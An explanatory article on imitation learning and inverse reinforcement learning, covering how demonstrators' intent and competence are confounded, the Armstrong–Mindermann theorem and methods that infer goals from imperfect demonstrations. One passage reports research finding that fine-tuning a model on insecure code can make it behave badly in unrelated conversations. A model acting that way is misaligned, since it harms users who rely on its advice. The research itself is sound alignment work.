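# Separating what demonstrators intend from how well they perform in imitation training data

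## What are intent and competence in training data?

Imitation learning means training a model to reproduce demonstrated behaviour, such as driving a car, moving a robot arm or writing text. The demonstrator may be a person, a crowd or another model. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, are first trained to imitate an enormous body of human writing. A demonstrator's intent is whatever they were trying to bring about, and their competence is how reliably their actions serve that intent. Both shape the demonstration, but training data contains only the resulting behaviour. How far intent and competence can be separated, and which of them a model learns by imitating, are open questions.

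Votipka, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding security mistakes developers make*, studied 94 programs from a competition in which teams wrote software, attacked one another's work and lost points for security holes. One task was to carry messages between a cash machine and a bank. An attacker on the connection can record a genuine message, such as a deposit, and send it again. The usual defence is to give each message a unique number and have the bank refuse any number it has already seen. One team's 2015 entry looked up each incoming number in a list of past numbers, but the program never added any numbers to the list, so the check caught nothing. A separate test for old timestamps did limit how long an attacker could wait before resending a message.

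The team had forgotten a step, and there is little reason to doubt this, since the hole could only lose them points. If the same code turned up in a public repository with no contest around it, the programmer may have forgotten the step, copied the check without understanding that the list needs filling, or left the line out on purpose to use the hole later. A model would train on identical code in all three cases.

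### Four kinds of demonstrator

Crossing good and bad intent with high and low competence gives four cases, and a developer would want something different from each.

| Demonstrator | What they write | What a developer would want a model to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Well-meaning, skilled | A check that works | The aim and the method |
| Well-meaning, unskilled | A check with a line missing | The aim, and the check the programmer was trying to write |
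| Ill-meaning, skilled | A check that looks sound and fails on cue | How such holes work, so as to find and close them, without the wish to plant them |
| Ill-meaning, unskilled | A back door that any reviewer would spot, or one that fails to open | At most, how to recognise the attempt |

An honest but unskilled demonstrator and a skilled saboteur can write the same thing, but the developer wants the model to learn nearly opposite lessons from them. An unskilled saboteur who tries to plant a security hole and fails may write safe code, and a filter that checks only whether the code works will keep it.

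Competence in this sense depends on intent. The missing line is a failure if the programmer wanted a secure bank, but a success if they wanted a way in, so nobody can grade a demonstrator's competence without assuming something about their intent. Test suites and contest scores measure performance at a task set by someone else, which is the same as competence only when the demonstrator was trying to do that task. "Well-meaning" is also a coarse label. The contest rewarded speed and extra features as well as security, and a team that knowingly gave up a little security for speed would have had different priorities from the organisers without being saboteurs.

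Much of the literature assumes that demonstrators are competent. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) define imitation learning as learning from "proficient agents", whom they collectively call the expert. They also warn that an expert who is not fully proficient can pass errors to the imitator.

### What behaviour cloning optimises

The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning, which treats copying as a prediction problem. The data consists of pairs: a state s, the situation the demonstrator faced, and an action a, what they did in it. For a language model writing code, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or fragment of one. The model assigns a probability π(a|s) to each possible action, and training adjusts it to make this average as small as possible over the demonstrations:

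loss = average of −log π(a|s)

An example adds about 0.1 to the summed loss if the model gave the demonstrated action a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the probability was 0.01. The loss falls only when the model gives the demonstrated actions higher probability. It has no term for why the demonstrator chose those actions or whether they worked.

*Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) derives this loss from the goal of matching the demonstrator's behaviour. The derivation starts with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, between the demonstrator's choices and the model's. One part of the divergence depends only on the demonstrator, so training cannot change it. The other part is the expected value of −log π(a|s). With enough data and a flexible enough model, the loss is therefore lowest when the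 model's probabilities equal the demonstrators' frequencies. If three programmers in ten leave out the line in a given context, the best-scoring model leaves it out three times in ten. A model that always wrote the line would have an infinite loss, because it would give zero probability to something people did.

Real models reproduce programmers' slips. In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) gave small code models the lines leading up to each of 16,899 single-statement bugs from open-source Java projects, all of which had later been fixed. The models produced the buggy line far more often than the fixed one, and most often when the training data contained the bug but not the fix. The study counted only exact matches, which are harder to produce for the fixes because they tend to be longer, and it did not count correct code written in other ways.

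The probabilities are more informative. Perplexity, a standard measure of how improbable a text is under a model, is the exponential of the average −log probability per token, so it is the training loss in another form. StarCoder2-7B gave the fix the lower perplexity in 62% of pairs when its training data held only the fix, and in 44% when the data held only the bug. This is roughly what one would expect if the model were copying its training data. But when Al-Kaswan and colleagues compared the lowest token probability in each line, the fix had the higher value in 78% of the pairs where the data held only the bug. They read this as a sign that the model has learned something about correctness that its output often fails to show. That reading depends a good deal on the choice of measure, and the models are small by current standards.

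### Reward functions, planners and the Boltzmann rule

To reason about what the loss leaves out, researchers write it down separately. A reward function R gives a number to each action in each state, higher for what the demonstrator wants more. A policy π is the behaviour itself, a rule that says what the demonstrator does in each state. Between them stands the planner, a term from Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. A planner p takes in a reward function and puts out a policy:

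p(R) = π

The reward R represents intent, and the planner p represents competence, including lapses and biases. The forgetful team has a reward for secure banking and a planner that drops a line, while the saboteur has a reward for an open door and a planner that works. Both pairs produce the same policy π, and Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, without assumptions about the planner, no amount of observed behaviour can show which pair is correct. Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover R from behaviour, therefore has to assume something about p.

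The most common assumption is the Boltzmann choice rule. Under it, a person picks an option with probability proportional to exp(βR), the exponential of its reward multiplied by a number β. With only two options, a and b, dividing one exponential by the sum of both gives

P(a over b) = σ(β(R(a) − R(b)))

The left side is the probability that the person picks a rather than b. R(a) and R(b) are the rewards the person attaches to the two options, and only the difference between them affects the probability. σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The rationality parameter β controls how strongly choices follow reward. Suppose a is the version of the check with the missing line restored, b is the broken version, and the difference in reward is 1. At β = 0, the programmer is equally likely to write either version.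 They write the working version 73% of the time at β = 1 and about 95% of the time at β = 3, and the probability approaches 100% as β grows. Most authors don't use values below zero, but a negative β would describe someone who tends to pick the option they like less.

So the rule represents competence with one number, β, and the value an observer assumes for it determines how they interpret mistakes. An observer who assumes a very high β has to conclude from the missing line that the programmer wanted the hole. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports, from theory and experiments, that overestimating β is particularly harmful to inferring the reward. The choices alone don't reveal β, because doubling β and halving every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged. For this reason, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023)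 holds that estimating β requires some case where the reward is already known.

### Where language models meet human behaviour

Language models learn from three kinds of human data, and they meet them at different stages of training.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of books, web pages, forum posts and code. This is behaviour cloning in which everyone who wrote the text is a demonstrator, and for most of the text nobody has recorded what the writers wanted or how good they were. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes the usual result, a model that tends to reproduce the patterns in its data, including harmful ones. Intent can also be layered, as when a novelist does honest and skilful work by writing a convincing crook.

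Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, typically demonstrations of good answers to users' requests, written by people or by other models. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the loss is the same as in pretraining, except that it normally counts only the tokens of the answer, not those of the request. Developers know more about intent at this stage because they can tell the writers what to aim for, but a hired programmer who follows the brief can still forget a necessary line of code.

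Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses preference labels. Annotators, people paid to judge outputs, compare two answers and pick the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict their picks, and further training then shifts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. In RLHF, the demonstrated behaviour is the pick. An annotator who wants secure code but overlooks the missing line will pick the broken check, and that pick is recorded in the same way as any other.

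The reward model's loss for each comparison is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where r is the score it gives an answer. This is again the negative log-probability of the demonstrated choice, computed using the Boltzmann rule with β fixed at 1. The loss therefore treats every annotator as equally reliable on every question. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) object in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that people's errors are often systematic and depend on the question, so their stated preferences may not match their intentions.

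Many developers add a further stage of reinforcement learning in which a program checks the model's answers, for example by running tests on its code. This stage needs no demonstrator and can raise the model's skill above that of the people it first copied, though only at what the tests measure.

Unlike all of these, a system prompt does not change the trained model. It is text that a developer places before a conversation to give the model instructions or background, and the developer can use it to state an intent explicitly. For example, if the developer asks for deliberately vulnerable code for a security class, a missing line in that code is not a sign of malice.

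A model can pick up intent and competence without labels because both help it predict text. If earlier code in a file is careless, or a comment mentions a back door, a later line is more likely to be missing. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting text well requires modelling the beliefs and intentions of its author and of the people in it. They treat each fine-tuning example as evidence about what sort of character would produce it, and use this to explain why fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model behave badly in conversations unrelated to code.

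### Knowledge, planning and execution

Competence combines knowledge, planning and execution. A demonstrator can know the relevant facts but plan badly, or make a good plan but carry it out badly. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest much the same division when they trace human error to false beliefs, limited planning and forgetfulness.

The cash-machine task has an example of each. Of the 27 programs that Votipka and colleagues examined for it, seven had no defence against repeated messages, presumably because the teams did not know they needed one. Another team knew that their encryption required a fresh number for every message, but they designed a counter that went back to 1337 with each new transaction, so numbers were reused. The team with the empty list had the right design but left out a step. Across all three tasks in the study, such slips made up 21% of the 182 distinct security holes.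 The rest came from missing or mistaken ideas about security, which the researchers do not divide between knowledge and planning.

A single β describes some of these failures better than others. It fits execution errors fairly well, since slips are scattered and the same programmer will usually get the line right elsewhere. But someone who has never heard of the attack will leave the defence out every time, and random noise doesn't produce such a consistent error. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues on similar grounds for richer models of limited rationality.

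Two recent proposals keep β for unreliable choice and add a separate term for error about the reward. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), the demonstrator acts on an estimate of the reward that approaches the true one as they learn. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) gives each demonstrator a perceived reward R + ε, where ε is how far their idea of the task departs from the true reward. Beliaev and Pedarsani intend ε to measure accuracy, but the formula also fits a saboteur whose ε is large enough to reverse the reward, so ε can reflect intent as well as ignorance.

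Outsiders also find slips more easily than misunderstandings. Rival teams in the contest exploited 97% of the simple mistakes but only 71% of the holes that came from misunderstanding. In the log-keeping task, one team used a software library that automatically protected their records against tampering, but turned the protection off in a single explicit line. Votipka and colleagues classify this as a conceptual error, though anyone who saw that line outside the contest could reasonably suspect sabotage.

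## Can behaviour alone tell a mistake from a different goal?

More observation makes a person easier to predict, but it doesn't necessarily show what they were trying to do. Armstrong and Mindermann test this with an observer who already knows the person's whole policy π and how the world responds to each action, so further watching would add nothing. The observer only has to split π into a reward function R and a planner p, with p(R) = π.

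A system that only imitates doesn't need to separate the demonstrator's goal from their mistakes, because copying requires only the demonstrator's policy, π. The separation matters once developers want the system to outperform the demonstrator, since its performance is then judged by the demonstrator's own goal. Christiano described the difficulty informally in 2015, and Armstrong and Mindermann formalised it in theorems.

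### Any goal fits any behaviour

Their basic theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. The proof takes two lines:

1. Let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function.
2. Then p(R) = π, whatever R is.

The team that forgot to fill its list of message numbers may have wanted a secure bank, an insecure one, or something unrelated to security, such as a program with as many vowels as possible. For each of these goals, there is a planner that produces exactly the code the team wrote. This ambiguity arises only because the observer is free to choose the planner p. Once the observer fixes the planner, behaviour does carry information about the reward, because most planners turn different rewards into different behaviour.

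The uncertainty can also lead to high regret, which is the amount by which a policy's reward falls short of the best achievable. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result on corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever an assistant does without knowing R, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the maximum possible. Every reward function is compatible with the observed behaviour, so the observer can't rule that one out.

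### The degenerate and reversed pairs

Some pairs that fit the data are absurd, and they are easy to construct. The notation −p means a planner that negates every reward, so (−p)(R) = p(−R).

| Pair | What the person wants | How the person acts |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward: (p_π, 0) | Nothing at all | Does π regardless of any goal |
| Greedy planner, reward for what was done: (p_g, R_π) | To take exactly the actions they took, each worth 1, with every other action worth 0 | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
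| Both of those reversed: (−p_g, −R_π) | To avoid every action they took | Takes the worst action every time |
| The true pair reversed: (−p, −R) | The opposite of what they really want | Gets everything backwards |

Under the greedy pair, the person wanted to do whatever they did, so they never made a mistake. The indifferent pair leaves them with no goals to fail at. The reversed pair fits because, by definition, the two minus signs cancel: (−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

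On the reversed reading, the forgetful team wanted someone to rob the bank but was almost always wrong about how to make that possible. They secured nearly everything by mistake, and the missing line was the only thing they got right. Nobody would believe this, but it is consistent with the code.

### Why simpler explanations don't win

The obvious reply is Occam's razor, and in most of machine learning a preference for simple hypotheses does get around theorems of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. Their argument runs as follows, with c standing for a small constant:

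- Anyone who has a compatible pair (p, R) can compute π by applying p to R, so K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c.
- Anyone who has π can build the indifferent pair by wrapping π in a planner that disregards its input and adding a zero, so K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(π) + c.
- Together these give K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + 2c for every compatible pair.

The indifferent pair is therefore about as simple as any explanation can be, and the same reasoning covers the greedy pair and its reversal.

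Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with supporting arguments, that the true pair is much more complex. It has to separate goal from bias in every choice. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers shifted what those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner has to include the size of that shift in each case, which can't be determined from the prices people offered alone.

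The argument about the reversed pair doesn't depend on a conjecture. Adding two minus signs barely lengthens a program, so (−p, −R) is about as simple as (p, R), however complex (p, R) is. At best, a preference for simplicity ranks a person's goal and its exact opposite about equally.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider some fixes. Penalising a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the degenerate pairs, because they can run about as fast as π. Requiring the planner and the reward to be similarly complex would exclude the indifferent and greedy pairs, but a combination that uses the indifferent pair in half of all situations and the greedy pair in the other half can still meet the requirement. The reversed version of the true pair also meets it whenever the true pair does.

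### Watching in more situations

More varied observations do help when the observer already knows the planner. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that observing behaviour in environments with sufficiently different dynamics guarantees that the inferred reward carries over to new settings, even if the reward isn't fully determined. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a similar result for demonstrators with a particular form of noisy rationality.

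Observing the demonstrator in more environments doesn't separate a mistake from a different goal when the planner is unknown. If the planner also takes the environment w as an input, then (−p)(w, −R) = p(w, R) for every w, so the pairs (p, R) and (−p, −R) produce the same behaviour in every environment. More environments do count against less tidy explanations, because a simple planner that has to work in all of them can't consist of a separate arbitrary rule for each one.

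### The missing line under the choice rule

The ambiguity is easy to compute under the Boltzmann choice rule. A coder writes the version with the hole with probability σ(βd), where d is the reward they attach to that version minus the reward they attach to the safe one.

| Coder | d | β | βd | Writes the hole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the hole and is fairly reliable | +1 | 2 | 2 | 88% |
| Wants safe code but errs systematically | −1 | −2 | 2 | 88% |
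| Chooses at random | +1 or −1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

A negative β can have an ordinary cause. A coder who learned the check from a faulty tutorial, and believes the broken version is correct, will usually write code with the hole despite wanting code without it.

An observer who sees holes 88% of the time can calculate that βd = ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2. Ten thousand more samples would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't separate β from d. Only the sign of d determines which version the coder prefers, and the data don't reveal it. If holes appear 50% of the time, the product is zero, which fits equally well with a coder who can't tell the two versions apart and one who doesn't care which they write.

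Suppose the same coder also leaves code uncommented 73% of the time, which gives a product of 1. If β is the same for both choices, the hole matters twice as much to this coder as the missing comments do, and the coder either wants both or wants neither. So the data can determine the relative sizes of all the coder's preferences, but not whether all their signs should be reversed. The same ambiguity about sign arises with several annotators who have different values of β.

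### Objections to the theorem

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the symbol "0" stands for the true planner and reward, which would make that pair the simplest of all. Armstrong and Mindermann concede this. Their results hold for "reasonable" languages, in which a few basic operations, such as negating a function or finding its largest value, take little code. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, which leaves a gap in the formal argument. This gap is of little practical help, though, because a designer would have to know the true pair already to create a language that favours it.

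Another objection is that the same argument would apply to physics, which works well enough. Physicists split what they observe into laws and starting conditions, and silly splits exist there too. Perhaps the shortest description of human behaviour also uses something like goals and biases, in which case the true pair would be no more complex than the degenerate ones. This is a fair challenge to the conjecture, but it doesn't affect the reversed pair, which is as simple as the true pair either way. A physicist who wants predictions can use either of two splits that predict the same things, but an assistant has to act on the R in its pair, and R and −R lead to opposite actions.

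People regularly infer one another's goals and mostly agree about them, which is the most natural objection to the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that the theorem applies to people as well, so people must be relying on shared assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. These "normative assumptions" are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. Sharing them explains why people agree, but doesn't show that the assumptions are right. The agreement also has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

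Armstrong and Mindermann use a hand of poker to illustrate how much an observer takes for granted. Alice holds a full house of kings and tens, which only four tens could beat. Her opponent Bob is unlikely to have them, but he has been betting as if he did. Alice calls. She may want to win his money and think, from the odds, that her hand is better. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confidence, that his hand is better. These opposite goals lead to the same call. In practice, an observer would watch how she plays when she knows Bob's cards, but this helps only if we assume that she then plays sensibly for whatever she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking instead at how her brain reaches the decision, to see whether it calculates from the cards or from Bob's manner. That would settle the question if an observer could tell what each part of her brain represents.

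### Learning the planner from data

If assumptions about the planner are unavoidable, perhaps they can be weak. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to have a neural network learn how a demonstrator plans. Their motivating example is a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer with the wrong model of the student's bias might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night.

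The demonstrators were simulated, so the researchers could compare each inferred reward with the true one. Each demonstrator moved around small grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. One planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, overestimated or underestimated the risk of slipping, or gave in to nearby temptations. Each type also had a noisy version, making twelve in all. The score was the true reward that a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred goal, as a percentage of the maximum possible.

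Shah and colleagues tried two ways to tell mistakes from different goals. In one, they gave the network the rewards for 7,000 tasks so that it could learn the planner, then had it infer the rewards for 1,000 others. In the other, they gave it no rewards. They first trained it to imitate a perfect planner and then adjusted it from there, assuming that demonstrators are close to optimal.

| Method | Average score over the twelve demonstrators |
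|---|---|
| Planner learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Planner learned from a near-optimal start | 86.4% |
| Fixed assumption: noisy (Boltzmann) demonstrator | 79.7% |
| Fixed assumption: optimal demonstrator | 67.0% |
| Planner and reward learned together with no such start | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates the theorem. For the demonstrator who planned perfectly, the network without the near-optimal start predicted 72% of actions on new grids, against 64% for the network that had it. Selecting a network by predictive accuracy would therefore have meant choosing an inferred reward worth 2.6% of the maximum over one worth 88.5%.

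Shah and colleagues were lukewarm about their own idea of learning demonstrators' biases, because they judged that the gain was much smaller than the loss from planning approximately with a neural network. On the perfect demonstrator, an exact planner scored 98% and the learned planners about 87%. Their full results seem more favourable to the idea. The exact planner averaged only 72% over all twelve demonstrators because it didn't allow for noise, scoring about 9% on two of the noisy demonstrators and about 48% on two others. Exact planning works well when the assumption behind it is right, but the study didn't run this comparison on real people, so it is unclear how often the assumption would be right.

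### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

Most methods fix the planner in advance and rely on a rough model being good enough. Whether it is depends on what the model gets wrong. Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a wrong β does little damage if the demonstrator really follows the Boltzmann rule and the assumed and true values of β are both positive, because the inferred reward is then the true one multiplied by a constant. (Overestimating β can still do harm when data are scarce or the scale of the reward is fixed in advance.) An observer who assumes the Boltzmann rule will also recover the right optimal behaviour from demonstrators who break it, as long as their most likely action is always the best one. The coder with β = −2 fails that condition, since their most likely action is the worst. Assuming perfect optimality leaves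 no room for any error in the model of the demonstrator.

The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward is worth if it comes one step later, is more likely to mislead. Suppose a function Φ gives each state a score, and γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is added to the reward for each step from state s to state s′. Over a whole sequence of steps, these additions cancel except for a term that depends only on the starting state, which the person's choices cannot affect. The person's behaviour therefore stays the same, and an observer cannot rule out the altered reward.

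Now suppose that the observer assumes a rate γ₁ and the true rate is γ₂. Then

γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′)

Only the part in square brackets is harmless at the true rate. The remainder can outweigh the real reward even when the two rates are almost equal, because Φ can be arbitrarily large. For example, if γ₁ is 0.95, γ₂ is 0.94 and some state has a Φ of 1,000, the inferred reward includes a spurious bonus of 10 for entering that state.

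In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate proved that a nearly correct discount rate does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, although they had presumed in 2022 that it would lead to one. On a scale where 0 means that two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 is the largest possible distance, even a tiny error in the discount rate can produce a distance of 0.5 or more. The same is true of errors about how the environment responds to actions.

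Small errors in measuring the behaviour can also lead to the wrong inferred preference. With β = 2, a coder whose d is +0.01 writes the hole 50.5% of the time, and one whose d is −0.01 writes it 49.5% of the time. They behave almost identically but have opposite preferences. These worst-case results show that correct inference isn't guaranteed, not that it usually fails. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the candidate rewards might restore some guarantees, if the true reward is among those left.

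Irrationality doesn't in itself prevent an observer from inferring what someone wants. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person avoids a hole regardless of which of two rewards is larger, while an optimist risks the hole and heads for the larger reward. An observer who knows about the optimism learns more about the rewards from the optimist than from the rational person.

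### Information that breaks the tie

An observer who knows a person's goal on some tasks can infer their planner from those tasks and apply it to others. Suppose both coders who write the hole 88% of the time enter a contest that penalises security holes, so that d = −1 for both. The coder with β = 2 now writes the hole 12% of the time, and the coder with β = −2 still writes it 88% of the time. The observer can tell them apart from their contest records, provided that people plan in the same way in both settings. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people may have different habits and biases for different kinds of task.

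Asking people can also provide evidence. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that learns from demonstrations and looks for features of the task that they leave unclear. A person who disregards such a feature may not care about it or may not have noticed it, so the robot directs the person's attention to it and collects new demonstrations. Its model assumes the same reward function before and after the request but uses separate rationality parameters, which are high afterwards for the features the person was asked to consider. A code reviewer who asks why the list is always empty does something similar. But the answer is itself behaviour, so it identifies the goal only if the reviewer can assume that the coder is honest.

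Limits on irrationality can also exclude the reversed pair. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) sets a limit ε on how much reward each demonstrator could be losing compared with perfect behaviour, and keeps only the reward functions that respect everyone's limit. In the coding example, someone who writes the hole 88% of the time loses 0.12 on average if they want the hole, and 0.88 if they want safe code. Any limit between 0.12 and 0.88 therefore leaves only the reading in which they want the hole.

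Demonstrators with different gaps in their knowledge can greatly narrow the set of possible goals. Kim and colleagues simulated a grid with 20 shortcuts and demonstrators who each knew only one of them. When they scored the best route by the reward inferred from one demonstrator, it fell short by 0.389. With 20 demonstrators the shortfall was 0.043, while the shortfall for a standard method that fits a single noise model to all the data stayed near 0.55.

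Two problems remain. A reward that is the same everywhere satisfies every limit, since nobody can fall short of it. Kim and colleagues exclude it by adding a baseline policy that they assume is worse than the demonstrators. The limits also have to come from outside the demonstrations. If the coder is honest but learned the check from a bad tutorial, an observer who sets ε at 0.5 will rule out the coder's real goal and conclude that the coder wanted the hole.

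## How can a goal be inferred from imperfect demonstrations?

The same behaviour can result from a mistake or from a different goal, so any method that infers a goal from behaviour alone has to assume something about how demonstrators fail. Suppose a driver sometimes takes the slower of two routes to work. An observer will explain that choice differently depending on what they assume about the driver's mistakes.

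| Assumed cause of mistakes | How the observer explains the slower route |
|---|---|
| Random error | The driver slipped |
| A known bias or false belief | The driver gave in to a bakery on the way, or thought the faster road was closed |
| Limited thinking | Finding the faster route took more planning than the driver did |
| Differences in skill | This driver is less reliable than others, or has a mistaken idea of what makes a route good |
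| Whatever a ranking reveals | The trip was worse, because someone ranked it below the others |

### Random error

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which dates from 2008, assumes that mistakes are random. It describes each trip τ by a list of features f(τ), such as its length and number of hills, and gives each feature a weight. The reward is the weighted sum θ·f(τ), where θ is the list of weights. Earlier methods looked for a policy whose trips had the same average features as the demonstrators' trips, but many policies satisfy that condition. The maximum-entropy method chooses the most random of them, so that the policy has no preferences beyond those needed to match the data. If every action has a predictable result, the probability of a trip is

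P(τ) ∝ exp(θ·f(τ))

This is the Boltzmann rule for whole trips, with β absorbed into the weights. If results are uncertain, the method applies the rule one step at a time:

- Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ × (average V of the next state)
- V(s) = log of the sum of exp(Q(s,a)) over all actions
- π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

Q is the value of taking action a in state s, and V is the value of being in s for someone who keeps choosing in the same noisy way. Training adjusts θ in proportion to the average features in the data minus the average features the current model predicts.

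In the two-route example, let the only feature be 1 for the better route and 0 for the other. Ann takes the better route 73% of the time. At θ = 0, the model predicts 50%, so training raises θ until σ(θ) = 0.73, at θ = ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1.0. Ben takes the better route 95% of the time, so his θ is ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9. These choices could mean that Ben is about three times as rational as Ann, if they care equally about a good route, or that he cares about three times as much, if they are equally rational.

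With equal numbers of trips from each demonstrator, 84% of the trips in the pooled data take the better route, and a maximum-entropy policy fitted to them takes it equally often. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove more generally that the fitted policy gets exactly the demonstrators' average reward. To do better, a developer has to discard the noise and always choose the route with the highest inferred reward.

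That step is right only if the noise came from mistakes. Economists use nearly the same formula, but *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that they usually attribute the apparent randomness to information the observer lacks. Ann may have taken the other route on days when she had a child to drop at school. If so, she made no mistakes, and a navigation system that always sent her along the supposedly better route would serve her worse than one that copied her behaviour.

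Inverse reinforcement learning can still be useful at scale. The same survey describes a Google Maps project that fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16–24%. The survey identifies no larger published application to a real-world problem.

Systematic mistakes do more damage than random ones. *Human irrationality* describes a short-sighted person in a grid who heads for a reward at the bottom because a reward at the top is too far away for them to consider. An observer who assumes random error concludes that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one. In simulations, the harm from wrongly assuming random error was much larger than the differences between kinds of irrationality when the observer knew which kind was present.

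Theoretical results support this. Skalse and Abate prove that if the inferred reward has to rank every possible policy correctly, the Boltzmann model tolerates a wrong β but no other error. In 2022 they also found that the maximum-entropy model tolerates fewer kinds of error than the simple Boltzmann model, but more than a model that assumes perfect behaviour. Kim and colleagues argue that fitting by likelihood tends to assign high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, including their habitual mistakes.

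### Named biases and false beliefs

An observer who knows which mistakes to look for can sometimes infer a demonstrator's goal despite them. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value.

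Evans and colleagues represent temptation with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, and k sets how impatient the person is. If k is 1 and each step is a day, $100 today counts as 100 and $110 tomorrow counts as 55, so the person takes the $100. If the same two payments are 30 and 31 days away, they count as about 3.2 and 3.4, so the person plans to wait for the larger one, but changes their mind on day 30 and takes the $100.

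The researchers tested the idea on walks through a small grid of streets with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. Suppose a donut is worth 10, a meal at the cafe is worth 15, and the cafe is two steps beyond a donut shop. The walker divides each value by one plus the number of steps to reach it. Six steps before the shop, the donut counts as 10/7 ≈ 1.4 and the meal as 15/9 ≈ 1.7, so the walker heads for the cafe. One step before the shop, the donut counts as 10/2 = 5 and the meal as 15/4 = 3.75, so the walker goes in for a donut. A "naive" walker does not foresee this change, while a "sophisticated" one does and takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

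The observer knows neither the walker's preferences nor their weaknesses. Evans and colleagues therefore considered every combination of preferences, beliefs, impatience, noise and type of walker (consistent, naive or sophisticated), and used Bayes' rule to work out how probable each was given the walks:

P(walker | actions) ∝ P(actions | walker) × P(walker)

In one test, the walker ate at the donut shop twice and at the cafe once, taking the long way round to the cafe. A model with only random error inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the cafe trip as noise. The fuller model gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the cafe, and this rose when the researchers lowered the prior probability of noisy choices. The long route is better explained by a wish to avoid temptation than by a preference for donuts.

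Nobody knows the right answer in this test, because the walker was invented. Evans and colleagues used the judgement of 50 volunteers as their standard, and 54% of them thought the walker preferred the cafe. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the result is compatible with an even split. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human opinion.

A false belief can explain the same detour. If the noodle shop on the long route was closed, the walker may have gone there for noodles without knowing this, then settled for the cafe. When volunteers wrote their own explanations without being told what the walker knew, they mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The model ranked these explanations similarly.

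The method can detect only the biases on its list. Some volunteers suggested that the walker wanted variety or enjoyed a long walk, but a model without those possibilities can account for such behaviour only as temptation, ignorance or noise. The noise parameter can't go below zero, so the method also excludes anyone who systematically chooses what they like least, which is how it avoids the reversed reading.

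### Limited thinking and limited ability

Some people choose badly because they stop thinking too soon. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) describes a person in a maze who picks an orange star over a blue one when both are easy to reach. When the path to the orange star is harder to work out, even though it is no longer than before, the person goes to the blue star. The Boltzmann rule can't explain this switch because its probabilities depend on how good each option is, not on how hard it is to find.

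Jacob and colleagues replace random error with a budget n, the number of steps of search a person carries out before acting:

P(a|s) = Σₙ P(n | person) × πₙ(a | s; R)

Here πₙ is what a planner with budget n and reward R would do. The observer doesn't know how long the person thought each time, so the formula averages over all possible budgets. Fitting it to data gives a reward for the whole group and a distribution of budgets for each person or subgroup. The calculation is practical when the search improves its answer step by step, because a 20-step search also produces the answers for all the smaller budgets.

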